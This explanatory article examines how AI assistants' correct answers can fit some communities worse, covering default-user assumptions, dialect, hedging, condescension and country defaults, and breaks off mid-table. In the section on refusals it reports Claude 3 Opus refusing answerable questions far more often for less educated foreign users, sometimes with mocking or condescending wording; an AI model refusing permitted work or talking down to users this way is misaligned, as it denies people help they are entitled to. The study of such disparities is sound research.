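# How equally accurate AI answers can serve some communities less well than others

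## What an accuracy score leaves out

Researchers compare chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude mainly by accuracy, meaning how often their answers are right. But a right answer can still suit one reader better than another. It may use examples that don't fit the reader's life, or take a tone the reader did nothing to invite. When this keeps happening to readers from the same communities, it becomes a problem of fairness, and accuracy scores reveal almost none of it.

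Suppose two people have just learned that they have type 2 diabetes, and each asks an assistant what to eat. The assistant recommends the plate method, which is standard dietary guidance, to both. *Empowering Pharmacists in Type 2 Diabetes Care* describes the method as filling half of a nine-inch plate with non-starchy vegetables, a quarter with lean protein, and a quarter with carbohydrate-rich food such as grains, potatoes or fruit. The assistant gives oatmeal and wholewheat toast as examples. One of the two eats oatmeal most mornings and can follow the advice at once. The other eats rice, roti (a flat wheat bread common in South Asia) or injera (a spongy sour flatbread from Ethiopia and Eritrea), and has to work out how much roti replaces a slice of toast and how to measure a quarter of a plate when the family eats from one large platter.

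The advice is correct for both of them. According to *Cultural specificity and linguistic diversity in medical nutrition therapy education resources*, the plate method can accommodate traditional foods and ways of cooking, so the examples could change while the guidance stays the same. The oatmeal is a mismatch, meaning a place where a correct answer does not fit its reader's language, circumstances or standing. Converting toast into roti is adaptation work, the effort a reader spends making a correct answer fit their situation. The person who didn't have to convert anything is the default user, the kind of person an answer is implicitly written for when the question does not say who is asking.

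Human advisers create the same problem. In *Gestational diabetes mellitus*, a study of South Asian immigrant women in Melbourne, participants had heard that they should steam their vegetables and grill their meat. "I have no idea how to prepare these," said one. *Implementation and translation of evidence-based dietary strategies for type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 review, reports that Western-style guidance in Cambodia overlooks staple meals and makes patients less willing to follow it. Dietitians interviewed for *The Perspectives of Diabetes Educators and Dietitians on Diet and Lifestyle Management* instead ask what a woman already eats, including roti and chapati, and adjust the amount of carbohydrate.

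*Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (Hussain and Grundy, 2025) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 often built meal plans around wholemeal English muffins, almond butter and almond milk. When asked to revise a plan for Pakistan, ChatGPT-4 switched to home-cooked chapati, local peanut butter and cow's milk. The cost of breakfast and snacks fell from roughly five or six Australian dollars to about one. The saving is approximate because the printed totals do not quite match the listed items, and some of it presumably comes from lower prices in Pakistan.

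Those models are now old. Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 76 invented patient cases in Turkish and English. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for how well their Turkish advice suited life in Türkiye. However, every prompt stated that the patient lived there, so the study didn't test what the models recommend without being told. Göz and colleagues also cite earlier findings that general models adapt to a cuisine on request and otherwise default to Western food. The leading models can therefore recommend suitable food, but readers may have to ask for it, and they may not know that asking would help.

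### How accuracy is scored

Aggregate accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are correct across all users and questions. A program can score a multiple-choice test by comparing each answer with a key, but open advice is harder to score. Göz and colleagues made a checklist for every patient, using rules and item templates that a dietitian had reviewed. For one woman with obesity and kidney disease, a good answer had to set a protein target of 37 to 53 grams a day. Each item earned full, half or no credit, and items about safety or the central targets counted double. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 earned about nine-tenths of the available points.

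The answer in the diabetes example gets full marks on such a checklist, whoever reads it, because it gives half the plate to vegetables and a quarter to carbohydrate. An item about roti would change the result, but someone has to think of writing it. Göz and colleagues did write some items of this kind, such as one requiring that a meal plan for a Turkish patient with coeliac disease contain no bulgur or simit (a bread ring), but they still needed a separate scale for cultural fit.

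Averaging can also hide differences between groups. If 900 users get correct answers 95% of the time and 100 users get them 70% of the time, overall accuracy is 92.5%, which looks good. A developer who wants to raise that number by 0.9 points can improve accuracy by one point for the large group or nine points for the small group, and improving it for the large group will usually be easier. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm in language models, is based on the premise that the worst failures drive such harm, not average behaviour.

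The obvious fix is to score accuracy separately for each group. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the term "capability fairness" for performance that is equal, or justifiably different, across groups. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to medical questions by varying the patient's gender or ethnicity and measuring the gap in accuracy. Separate scores are worth reporting because some of the models they tested do well on neutral questions and still show severe demographic bias.

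An accuracy score doesn't take the reader into account. The score *s(q, a)* of answer *a* to question *q* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two groups ask the same questions and receive the same answers, their average scores are identical, however badly the answers suit one of the groups. Detecting that difference requires a measure *f(q, a, r)*, where *r* represents the reader, including what they eat (roti, for example), what they can afford and what they already know. This measure is much harder to build because no answer key contains *r*. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that model outputs alone are an insufficient basis for judging a whole system's fairness, because its effects depend on where it is used and who uses it.

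### How an assistant comes to prefer oatmeal

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers build the model in two broad stages, and either stage can lead it to serve some readers better than others.

In the first stage, developers collect a large amount of text, filter it for quality and train the model to predict what comes next. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that this favours common facts, because the expected adjustment for a fact is proportional to how often it occurs in the training text. Suppose English-language pages about diabetes mention oatmeal a thousand times for each mention of injera. Oatmeal then gets about a thousand times the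 training signal and becomes the likely continuation when a question doesn't indicate a cuisine. The choice of text matters as well. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists web scraping and quality filtering among the steps that over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, developers show it examples of instructions with good responses, then tune it on human ratings. People compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the assistant towards answers with high predicted ratings. A rater who eats oatmeal for breakfast has no particular reason to mark down an answer that recommends it. Badhe and colleagues also describe a tendency towards generic responses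 that leave out specific but rare details. Tuning can also reduce bias. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) found fewer harmful stereotypes linked to users' names after tuning than before.

More text from under-represented communities may not solve the problem by itself. In the Turkish study, two of the nine models were small ones that their developers had adapted specifically to Turkish, and they received the lowest marks for cultural fit, 2.3 and 2.9 out of 5. The large general models did far better without such adaptation. Size and general ability may explain much of that difference, but Turkish training text was clearly not enough on its own.

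### Names for the harms

In a 2017 conference paper, Kate Crawford, Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished two kinds of harm from unequal treatment by software, allocative and representational. An allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", as Gizmodo quoted Crawford that year. Denial of a mortgage is one example. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) define representational harm as representing some social groups less favourably than others, demeaning them, or failing to recognise that they exist. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain which behaviours are harmful, to whom, or why.

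The diabetes example fits neither category very well. Nobody refused the second patient anything, and the answer contained no insult. It is closer to quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works less well for some groups than for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 172 papers and frameworks, lists this as one of five main types of harm. It traces the harm to design choices that optimise a system for "particular imagined users", which is close to the idea of a default user. People experience the harm as alienation, lost benefit, or increased labour, meaning the extra time and effort that members of some groups spend to make a product work as well for them as it does for others.

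Shelby and colleagues' evidence on labour comes from speech recognition. One study in their review found that such systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and people compensated by changing how they talked. The patient who converts toast into roti also does extra work, even though the answer contains no error. Calling this a quality-of-service harm stretches the category a little, since Shelby and colleagues write about systems that underperform, but the burden is of the same kind.

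Quality-of-service harm makes an answer less useful to a person, who loses time, effort and perhaps the will to follow the advice at all. Representational harm instead diminishes the person's standing. If the assistant had told the second patient that traditional cooking was backward, the harm would have been representational even if the meal plan fitted perfectly.

Some researchers don't separate unequal service from representational harm. Blodgett and colleagues classify differences in system performance as representational harms, and *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) observes that work on generative AI often merges the two. An assistant that never mentions injera makes extra work for people who eat it, and it also treats them as if they were not there. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) accordingly counts unequal service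 as one of the ways representational harm comes about. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A better selection of recipes would save the patient some work but would not fix a condescending tone.

Eloundou and colleagues define first-person fairness as fairness towards the user in a given chat. The term identifies who is affected but not the type of harm. They contrast it with third-person fairness, which concerns people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants. Most earlier research on algorithmic fairness was about third-person fairness. For a chat assistant, fairness towards the user is more pressing, since people probably use chatbots to write their own résumés more often than to screen other people's. First-person fairness also covers more than accuracy. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that answers were equally accurate across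 users' names but occasionally differed in tone, complexity and detail.

### Two tools for looking past accuracy

In a paired test, researchers send an AI system the same question twice, change only the cue that signals the user's group, and compare the answers. The cue can be a name, a dialect, earlier messages or a direct statement. The design comes from the social sciences. Eloundou and colleagues describe a 2004 American experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious job applications to employers. Applications with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Chat assistants can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers have to compare many answers per cue.

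A paired test detects differences between answers, so it would not flag the diabetes example, where the problem is that the two answers are the same. The test can show that an assistant treats people differently because of who they seem to be. To show that an identical answer serves them unequally, someone must also judge how well the answer fits each person.

An automated judge is a language model that researchers use to rate or label another model's answers. Such judges make it practical to grade thousands of answers on qualities that have no answer key, such as tone or cultural fit. Researchers need to check these ratings against people's. In the Turkish study, a dietitian who did not know which model had written each answer agreed with a panel of automated judges on 271 of 300 checklist items.

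### Where wrong answers come in

Accuracy scores split by group can detect a different failure, in which an assistant is wrong more often for one group. Another of Hussain and Grundy's questions illustrates it: "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" ChatGPT-4 treated the figure as milligrams per decilitre, the usual unit in the United States, and described a life-threatening low. Many other countries use millimoles per litre, in which 25 is a dangerous high, equal to 450 in the American unit. Two later versions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, assumed millimoles and treated the reading as high. None of the three checked the unit first. As in the oatmeal example, the mistake comes from an unexamined guess about who is asking, but here the guess makes the answer wrong for some readers, with possibly fatal results.

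The two failures often occur together. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) cites studies in which factual accuracy varied with the user's identity, and others in which the completeness of the information or the values expressed varied. Researchers at MIT found both lower accuracy and condescending wording in answers to less educated and non-native English-speaking users. In the Turkish study, the overlap depended on the model. None of the five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google covered significantly less of the checklist in Turkish than in English, but one of the small Turkish-adapted models covered 39% in English and 26% in Turkish. A Turkish patient who relied on that model would have received less of the correct advice, along with a meal plan poorly suited to a Turkish kitchen.

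## Tone, hedging and condescension

Correct advice with suitable examples can still be unpleasant to read, and one reason is condescension. Wording is condescending when it implies less ability than the reader has shown, so the same sentence can insult one person and help another.

A patient with diabetes asks for his HbA1c result in simple words and is told, "This test shows your average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Yours is 8%, which is higher than most doctors aim for." A more technical answer would have served him less well. Another patient writes that she is a diabetes nurse, that her own HbA1c has reached 8% on metformin, and that she wants to compare the drugs she could add. If the reply to her opens with the same two sentences, it is still accurate, but it is condescending because it explains the test to someone who has said she is a diabetes nurse.

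Many people fall in between. They ask what an HbA1c of 8% means and reveal nothing else about themselves. A plain answer isn't condescending, because the question suggests that they don't know, and clear wording rarely bothers people who do. It would be condescending for the assistant to add that the details would only confuse them. It would also be condescending to give the plain version only to people who write in Jamaican English and the full version to everyone else, because dialect is not evidence of what someone can understand.

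Published definitions of condescension are similar. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) uses one from a 2022 research competition, in which condescending language "reveals a superior attitude towards others", often unconsciously. This definition suits human writers but is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can directly observe its attitudes, if it has any. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) gives an automated judge a more practical description. Its patronising category covers answers that help the user but assume low competence, for example by opening with "This is very easy, you just need to...". Neutral and supportive answers have separate categories. Under a behaviour specification quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), assistants should avoid patronising language and help without "over-explaining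 or diagnosing".

### Simple, polite and cautious wording

Condescension is hard to measure, so researchers often measure something else, such as reading level or the number of polite words. These measures are useful, but researchers can't tell from them whether an answer is condescending.

Reading level depends on sentence length and vocabulary. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs to follow a text:

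*grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59*

Sentences of 20 words with 1.6 syllables per word score at about grade 11, and sentences of 12 words with 1.4 syllables per word score between grades 5 and 6. The formula gives the HbA1c answer the same grade whether the nurse or the other patient receives it, so it can't detect condescension by itself. It can show whether an assistant simplifies more for some groups than for others without being asked.

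Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, averaged this formula with another one based on unfamiliar words. They put 2,000 work-related questions to three small open models and added a short statement of the user's gender, race or income, among other traits. Reading level hardly changed with race or gender. It did change with income in all three models, although mentioning the user's occupation as well generally reduced the differences. (Eloundou and colleagues found a slight tendency towards simpler language for users with female names.)

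Fuentes and Mueller also found a plausible mechanism. They compared a model's internal activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with its activity on sentences by self-described beginners. Shifting the activity towards the expert side made the model's answers harder to read, and shifting it towards the beginner side made them easier. A model that underestimates a user's expertise could therefore give that user answers that are too simple.

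An answer can be polite and still condescending, as in "I'd be delighted to explain this in terms you can manage." A difference in courtesy also doesn't prove that anyone was talked down to, since a more formal greeting for a professor is hardly an insult to a student. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) found that models varied considerably in how they used "dear" for different kinds of library patron.

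Hedging, which means softening a statement with words such as "might" or "perhaps", is harder to interpret. It can suggest that the reader shouldn't be trusted with a firm recommendation, but it can also leave the decision to them. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, and changed only the description of the student. The comments contained more words such as "consider", "might" and "potential" when the student was described as exceeding academic standards, and more such as "should", "correct" and "make sure" when the student was described as falling short.

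Praise can be condescending too. Comments for students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled contained more praise and less constructive criticism than comments for their counterparts. Some of these labels might justify different feedback, since a teacher who mentions a learning disability presumably wants the assistant to take it into account. But a student's race doesn't indicate whether they can handle criticism, so softer comments on an identical essay fit the definition of condescension.

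The general pattern was similar in all four models, the newest of which came out in 2024. Some of the percentages are less informative than they look. For example, Tan and colleagues report that describing a student as Black raised the share of certain words from about 1.0% to 2.9%, but they had picked those words for being more common in the same comments, so some increase was inevitable. The effects were smaller and less consistent when they used names such as Lakisha or Juan instead of explicit descriptions.

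### Replies to ten varieties of English

The most direct evidence on condescension comes from asking people how answers sound to them. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, collected about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. They told GPT-3.5 to reply to each message as its recipient. Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies to messages in that variety.

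The raters used a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). For condescension, they judged how much the writer of the reply treated the other person as less intelligent, inferior or less important. This is close to the definition above, but it leaves out what the person had given the writer reason to think about them.

GPT-3.5's replies to the eight non-standard varieties scored 25% higher for demeaning content than its replies to the two standard ones, 19% higher for stereotyping, 15% higher for condescension and 9% lower for comprehension. These percentages are relative differences between average ratings on the five-point scale, not shares of replies. For example, if replies to the standard varieties averaged 2.0 for condescension, replies to the others would average 2.3.

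The difference was modest but consistent. Replies to each of the eight varieties scored higher for condescension than replies to either standard variety, and replies to Jamaican and Singaporean English scored particularly high. The overall gaps remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

The raters also found the replies to non-standard varieties about 10% more respectful. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that standard English may itself have sounded respectful to the raters. A higher rating for respect does not rule out condescension, since a formal reply can be polite and still treat the other person as inferior.

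The study is weaker because it was not a paired test. Jamaican raters judged replies to Jamaican letters, while American raters judged replies to posts on Reddit, a discussion site, so the groups differed in their messages and raters as well as their dialect. People from different countries may use a five-point scale differently, and even speakers of the same dialect can disagree about tone.

The drop in comprehension may also explain some of the perceived condescension, since a reply that misses the point can seem condescending for that reason alone. And because GPT-3.5 was writing back to an acquaintance, there was usually no correct answer to give. So although speakers of these varieties rated its tone as worse, their ratings don't show that it gave them equally accurate advice in a worse tone.

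### Copying the user's dialect

One possible remedy is to answer in the user's own variety of English. GPT-3.5 rarely did so by default. Its replies to messages in standard American English contained 78% as many of that variety's distinctive features as the messages did. The figure was 72% for standard British English and between 2% and 16% for the other eight varieties.

Fleisig and colleagues then told the models to match the sender's dialect, formality and tone. With this instruction, GPT-3.5's ratings across all ten varieties fell by 6% for comprehension and rose by 9% for stereotyping, with no significant change in condescension. One Singaporean rater described the exaggerated Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) in a reply as "slightly cringeworthy". An African American rater was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect at all.

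GPT-4 imitated better than GPT-3.5. Under the same instruction to imitate, its replies scored 10% higher for comprehension and 6% higher for both warmth and friendliness, but also 18% higher for stereotyping. Stereotyping rose by 39% for the two standard varieties and 14% for the others, so the gap between them narrowed only because replies to standard English worsened more. The study has no ratings of GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so it doesn't measure how condescending the model's ordinary replies were.

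The models may simply have overdone the dialect. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six dialects compared pairs of responses, one in a restrained style intended for an assistant and the other in the style of a user. They preferred the restrained version in about 81% of comparisons and the other in about 4%. Their comments suggest that dialect features that sound natural from a user can sound wrong from an assistant.

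Newer models still answer African American English in standard English. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote the same requests in standard American English and several other varieties, and measured how much the replies moved towards the user's variety. A score of 0 means the replies to the two versions of a request were equally standard, and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did. No model scored above 0.009 for African American English. Scores for British spelling ranged from 0.09 to 0.21, and those for Nigerian Pidgin from 0.12 to 0.50.

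To find out where this comes from, Kou and colleagues examined the training stage in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used ten families of open models whose developers had published every stage. After they adjusted for how likely each reply already was, this stage favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families. The comparison sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary, so the varieties' social prestige might not be the cause.

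A reply in standard English is not condescending in itself. Kou and colleagues leave the speakers of each variety to decide whether a model should use it. They measured wording and did not ask anyone to rate tone, so their results don't show whether the 15% gap in condescension persists in newer models. It may well have shrunk if comprehension has improved, but that is a guess.

### Refusals in place of answers

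Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) at MIT studied tone on questions with right and wrong answers in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave three models from 2024 1,000 multiple-choice questions from science exams and 817 on common misconceptions. They put a short first-person biography of an invented user before each question. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies, with instructions to describe someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", in some cases with poor English. For highly educated users from different countries, the researchers adapted real biographies of PhD students.

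A response counted as a refusal if the model didn't choose any of the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions each model refused, averaged over both question sets.

| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
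| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused less educated foreign users three times as often as users with no biography. Being less educated or foreign had little effect on its own, and Claude refused less educated Americans slightly less often than users with no biography. The other two models had no similar pattern.

The researchers then read the refusals and labelled any condescending, patronising or mocking language. They found it in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for more educated users and for the other models. If the same share applied to less educated users from abroad, Claude gave condescending refusals to roughly 5% of all their questions.

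Some of this was crude mockery, such as "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words". Other refusals were polite. In one, Claude declined to give a confident answer "based on the background you shared", saying it did not want to mislead the user. It answered the same question correctly for a highly educated user and when given no biography. The refusal was courteous and cautious but also condescending, because the correct choice in a multiple-choice test does not depend on who is taking it.

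The mockery may sometimes have come from Claude treating the biography as a character to play and answering in that character's supposed voice. The biographies were in the first person, and the researchers deliberately gave the models no instructions about how to use them. The caricature would still be demeaning, but it would be a different failure from talking down to a user, and probably rarer in ordinary chats.

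Accuracy also fell, so this is a mixed case. On the science questions, Claude scored 95.6% with no biography, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian with otherwise similar details. Refusals count against the model in these figures and explain part of the drop. GPT-4 stayed within a point of its usual 96.2% for the same two users. Llama 3 did much worse for both on science, but on the misconception questions it scored higher for the Iranian user than with no biography (50.1% against 44.1%). Accuracy scores split by group would have shown Claude's drop for the Iranian user, but not the way it spoke to them.

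Refusals of this kind have probably become less common. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models refuse acceptable requests after a prompt assigns them a social identity. Refusal rates depended most on the model. Newer families mostly refused less, although newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more. The assigned identity also affected refusal rates, especially for some groups defined by race, gender or religion. Fewer refusals mean fewer chances for a condescending one, but the answers that replace them may still be condescending.

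### Hedging in career advice

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, looked for differences in tone when a model does answer. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and sent each one to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B under eight identities. In this paired test, only the opening sentence changed. It described the user as a younger or older man or woman, and as either US-born or an immigrant. Neither model refused any of the requests.

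To measure hedging, the researchers counted matches to a list of 18 expressions, including "might", "could" and "it depends". If answer *x* contains *w(x)* words and *c(x)* of these expressions, its hedging rate is

*Hedge(x) = 100 × c(x) / w(x)*

which is the number of hedges per 100 words. One "might" in a 150-word answer gives a rate of 0.67.

The clearest gap was in GPT-4's answers, where hedging averaged 0.73 for younger US-born men and 0.40 for older US-born women. Cohen's *d*, the average difference between paired answers divided by the standard deviation of those differences, was 0.50, a medium effect by convention. If identity made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 1.2% of such comparisons (*p* = 0.012). Younger immigrant men also received more hedging than older US-born women (*d* = 0.41, *p* = 0.033).

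Llama's answers differed most clearly in sentiment, which a program scored from positive and negative words. They were less positive for older immigrant women (0.55) than for younger immigrant men (0.75), with *d* = 0.39 and *p* = 0.047.

The hedging averages appear to be counts per answer, although the study's formula gives a rate based on word count. All 32 averages printed for hedging and politeness equal a whole number divided by 30, after rounding. Averaging counts over 30 answers would produce this pattern, but rates based on varying word counts generally would not. If they are counts, GPT-4 used 22 hedges in its 30 answers to the younger US-born men and 12 in its 30 answers to the older US-born women. The study's main result would then be a difference of ten hedges across 60 answers.

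A bigger problem is the number of comparisons. Eight identities make 28 pairs, and the researchers compared every pair on four measures (sentiment, hedging, politeness and negative tone) in two models, for a total of 224 comparisons. Even if identity had no effect, about 11 of these would fall below *p* = 0.05 by chance. The published tables show only the largest gaps in sentiment and hedging, and three of those have *p*-values below 0.05.

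The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 224 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0002, and the smallest *p*-value in the tables is more than fifty times larger than that. Counting only GPT-4's 28 hedging comparisons would raise the threshold to about 0.002, still far below the *p*-value of any reported gap. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. They call the work exploratory and ask for replication, but their abstract reports "significantly higher hedging toward younger male users" without that warning.

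Bonferroni's method is strict, so gaps that fail it aren't necessarily accidental. A better test would be a single comparison chosen in advance, such as all younger users against all older ones. If the averages are counts per answer, GPT-4 used 81 hedges in 120 answers to younger users and 57 in 120 answers to older users. Llama used 38 and 37. An effect of age in GPT-4 is therefore worth testing again with new requests, but there is no sign of one in Llama.

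Even if the gap were confirmed, it would be hard to interpret, because nobody asked younger men, or anyone else, how the advice came across. Younger men might read the extra hedges as a lack of confidence in them, or as room to make up their own minds.

### Which differences are well established

The best-established difference is that both GPT-3.5 and much newer models tend to answer African American English in standard English. This is weak evidence of condescension, since some speakers prefer replies in standard English. The evidence from school essays is more troubling. Four models changed their balance of praise and criticism when explicit labels were added to the same essays, so the quality of the writing can't explain the change.

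It is also well established that speakers of eight non-standard varieties of English rated GPT-3.5's replies as more condescending than speakers of standard English rated theirs. Dialect is a likely cause, but the study could not isolate its effect. The condescending refusals are convincing evidence of a fault in Claude 3 Opus under test conditions, but they came from one model and a handful of invented biographies. The evidence is only suggestive for differences in career advice and for any general claim that assistants hedge more with particular groups.

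All of this evidence about condescension comes from models released by 2024. Current models would not be hard to test. Kou and colleagues have produced 287 requests in both standard English and other varieties, and native speakers could rate the replies without knowing which version prompted them. The speakers would need to check the requests first, because a program generated the dialect versions by rule and nobody has rated how natural they sound.

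## Examples and circumstances an answer takes for granted

The correct answer to "When does the tax year end?" depends on the country. For individuals, it is 31 December in the United States, 31 March in India, 5 April in Britain and 30 June in Australia. An assistant that replies "31 December, and you then have until April to file with the IRS" (the American tax agency) assumes the user is American, although nothing in the question suggests it.

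If an answer to a tax question assumes that the reader is American, an American is its default user. One way to identify any answer's default user is to list what must be true of readers for them to use the answer as it stands. Readers of the tax answer have to owe American tax, while readers of breakfast advice might have to like oatmeal, own a toaster and live near a supermarket. Nobody has to choose these characteristics deliberately, and a reader can have some without the others. For example, an American who eats rice for breakfast is the default user of the tax answer but not of the breakfast advice.

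Researchers often study questions like the one about tax because the reply shows which country the model assumed. The assumption is harder to notice when the advice is correct everywhere and only the examples depend on the country.

### How a missing detail gets filled in

A question is underspecified when a good answer depends on something it leaves out, such as the country. A short formula describes roughly how a language model fills the gap:

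*P(answer | question) = Σ P(country | question) × P(answer | question, country)*

When a question doesn't name a country, the probability of an answer is its average probability across countries, weighted by how likely the question is to be about each one. The model doesn't calculate this average separately, but training on text from many countries has a similar effect. If 60% of English text about tax years is American and the rest comes from countries with other dates, the American date has a probability of about 60%. An assistant that always gives the most likely answer will then give the American date to everyone who doesn't name a country.

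In *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) point out that training text contains far more about Christmas than Diwali, and more about New York than Nairobi.

The language of a question affects which country's rules a chatbot assumes. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven American and Chinese models on 60 topics, such as unemployment insurance, in English and Mandarin, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models relied on American rules in 74.5% of their English replies and on China's rules in 53.3% of their Chinese replies. A Chinese speaker in Toronto could therefore get the wrong country's rules in either language.

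The second influence is tuning, which rewards the answers that raters like, although raters often don't know who asked the question. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators invented details about the user and the purpose of the question. The evaluators then relied less on surface features such as style, and in some cases the details reversed which of two models they preferred.

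*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that tuning strengthens the American default. The study put 44 questions to 32 models in 12 languages, asking about matters such as emergency numbers, currencies and the legal drinking age without naming a location. In languages other than English, half of the replies included the American answer, compared with an expected 26% based on how many countries share that answer. In every family of open models compared, the version tuned to follow instructions gave American answers more often than the untuned version.

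Mor-Lan and colleagues found that tuned models list more alternatives, and that the models whose lists grew most also showed the largest rise in American answers. Tuning may reward thoroughness, and the example models add may usually be the United States. Raters' nationality may therefore not be the main reason for the rise.

The third influence is that a chat window, unlike a tax form, has no box for the user's country, so nothing prompts the assistant to ask. In *LUCid* (2026), a study of long-term personalisation, most answers to location-sensitive questions assumed a Western setting without saying so. Wang and Suresh saw more caution when they gave no extra instructions. The American models then used American rules in 29% of their English replies, compared several countries in 35% and stayed general in another 35%. They may have been more cautious because the prompts were short headings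 such as "Legal protections against discrimination", which read more like encyclopedia entries than requests for help. When the models were told to give only one answer, the share using American rules rose to 70%, so a demand for brevity can make a model guess the country when it would otherwise answer more carefully.

### Where the assumptions appear

Many ordinary details in an answer depend on where and how the reader lives. "Plant your tomatoes in May, after the last frost" is good advice in much of the northern United States, but May is late autumn in Melbourne, and Lagos has no frost. Advice to improve a credit score before applying for a loan is little use where lenders don't use credit scores. A study plan that begins in September starts five months after the school year does in Japan. "Sit down with your partner and agree a budget" assumes that two people make the household's decisions,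 but grandparents who own the house or a brother who sends money home may also have a say. An offer to help with "the holidays" usually refers to those in December, which are not every reader's main holidays.

In Mor-Lan and colleagues' tests, the American default was strong for questions about government, infrastructure and language. It was weak for leisure and culture, where the models strongly favoured the largest countries among those that share a language. Across all subjects, Spanish replies over-represented Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States and under-represented countries such as Honduras and Bolivia.

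In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), too, the default user was often American, but not on every subject. When no culture was named, models' metaphors for time, death and freedom were closer to those they produced for American culture than to those for some other cultures. Metaphors for family did not show this pattern, and those for success and freedom were sometimes closer to another culture's metaphors than to American ones.

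The words "we" and "they" can place the reader too. "We tip 20%, but they find it rude in Japan" treats a Japanese reader as someone the conversation is about. Plum and colleagues describe experiments in which models completed sentences that began "We are" or "They are" for many pairs of groups. Models without instruction tuning tended to favour whichever group was "we" and often wrote something hostile about "they". Tuning weakened the pattern without removing it. (Pronouns are one part of how an answer is framed, the subject of an audit called FRANZ.)

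### Insiders and outsiders in interview scripts

Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, tested whether models write about some cultures as insiders and others as outsiders. They asked each model to play a journalist and write a complete interview with a resident of a country about its culture. The ten countries were the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Zambia, Mexico, Cuba and Papua New Guinea. Combining four prompt templates, five ages, four local names and five occupations gave 400 prompts per country, or 4,000 in total.

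OpenAI's o4-mini then judged whether the interviewer's language in each script suggested that they were "not part of the interviewee's culture". If it answered yes, the script counted as an outsider script. The table shows the percentage of outsider scripts for six of the countries.

| Model | United States | India | China | Zambia | Cuba | Papua New Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 59.8 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
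| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 39.5 | 48.9 | 62.3 | 51.5 | 94.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 20.6 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 70.1 | 85.0 |
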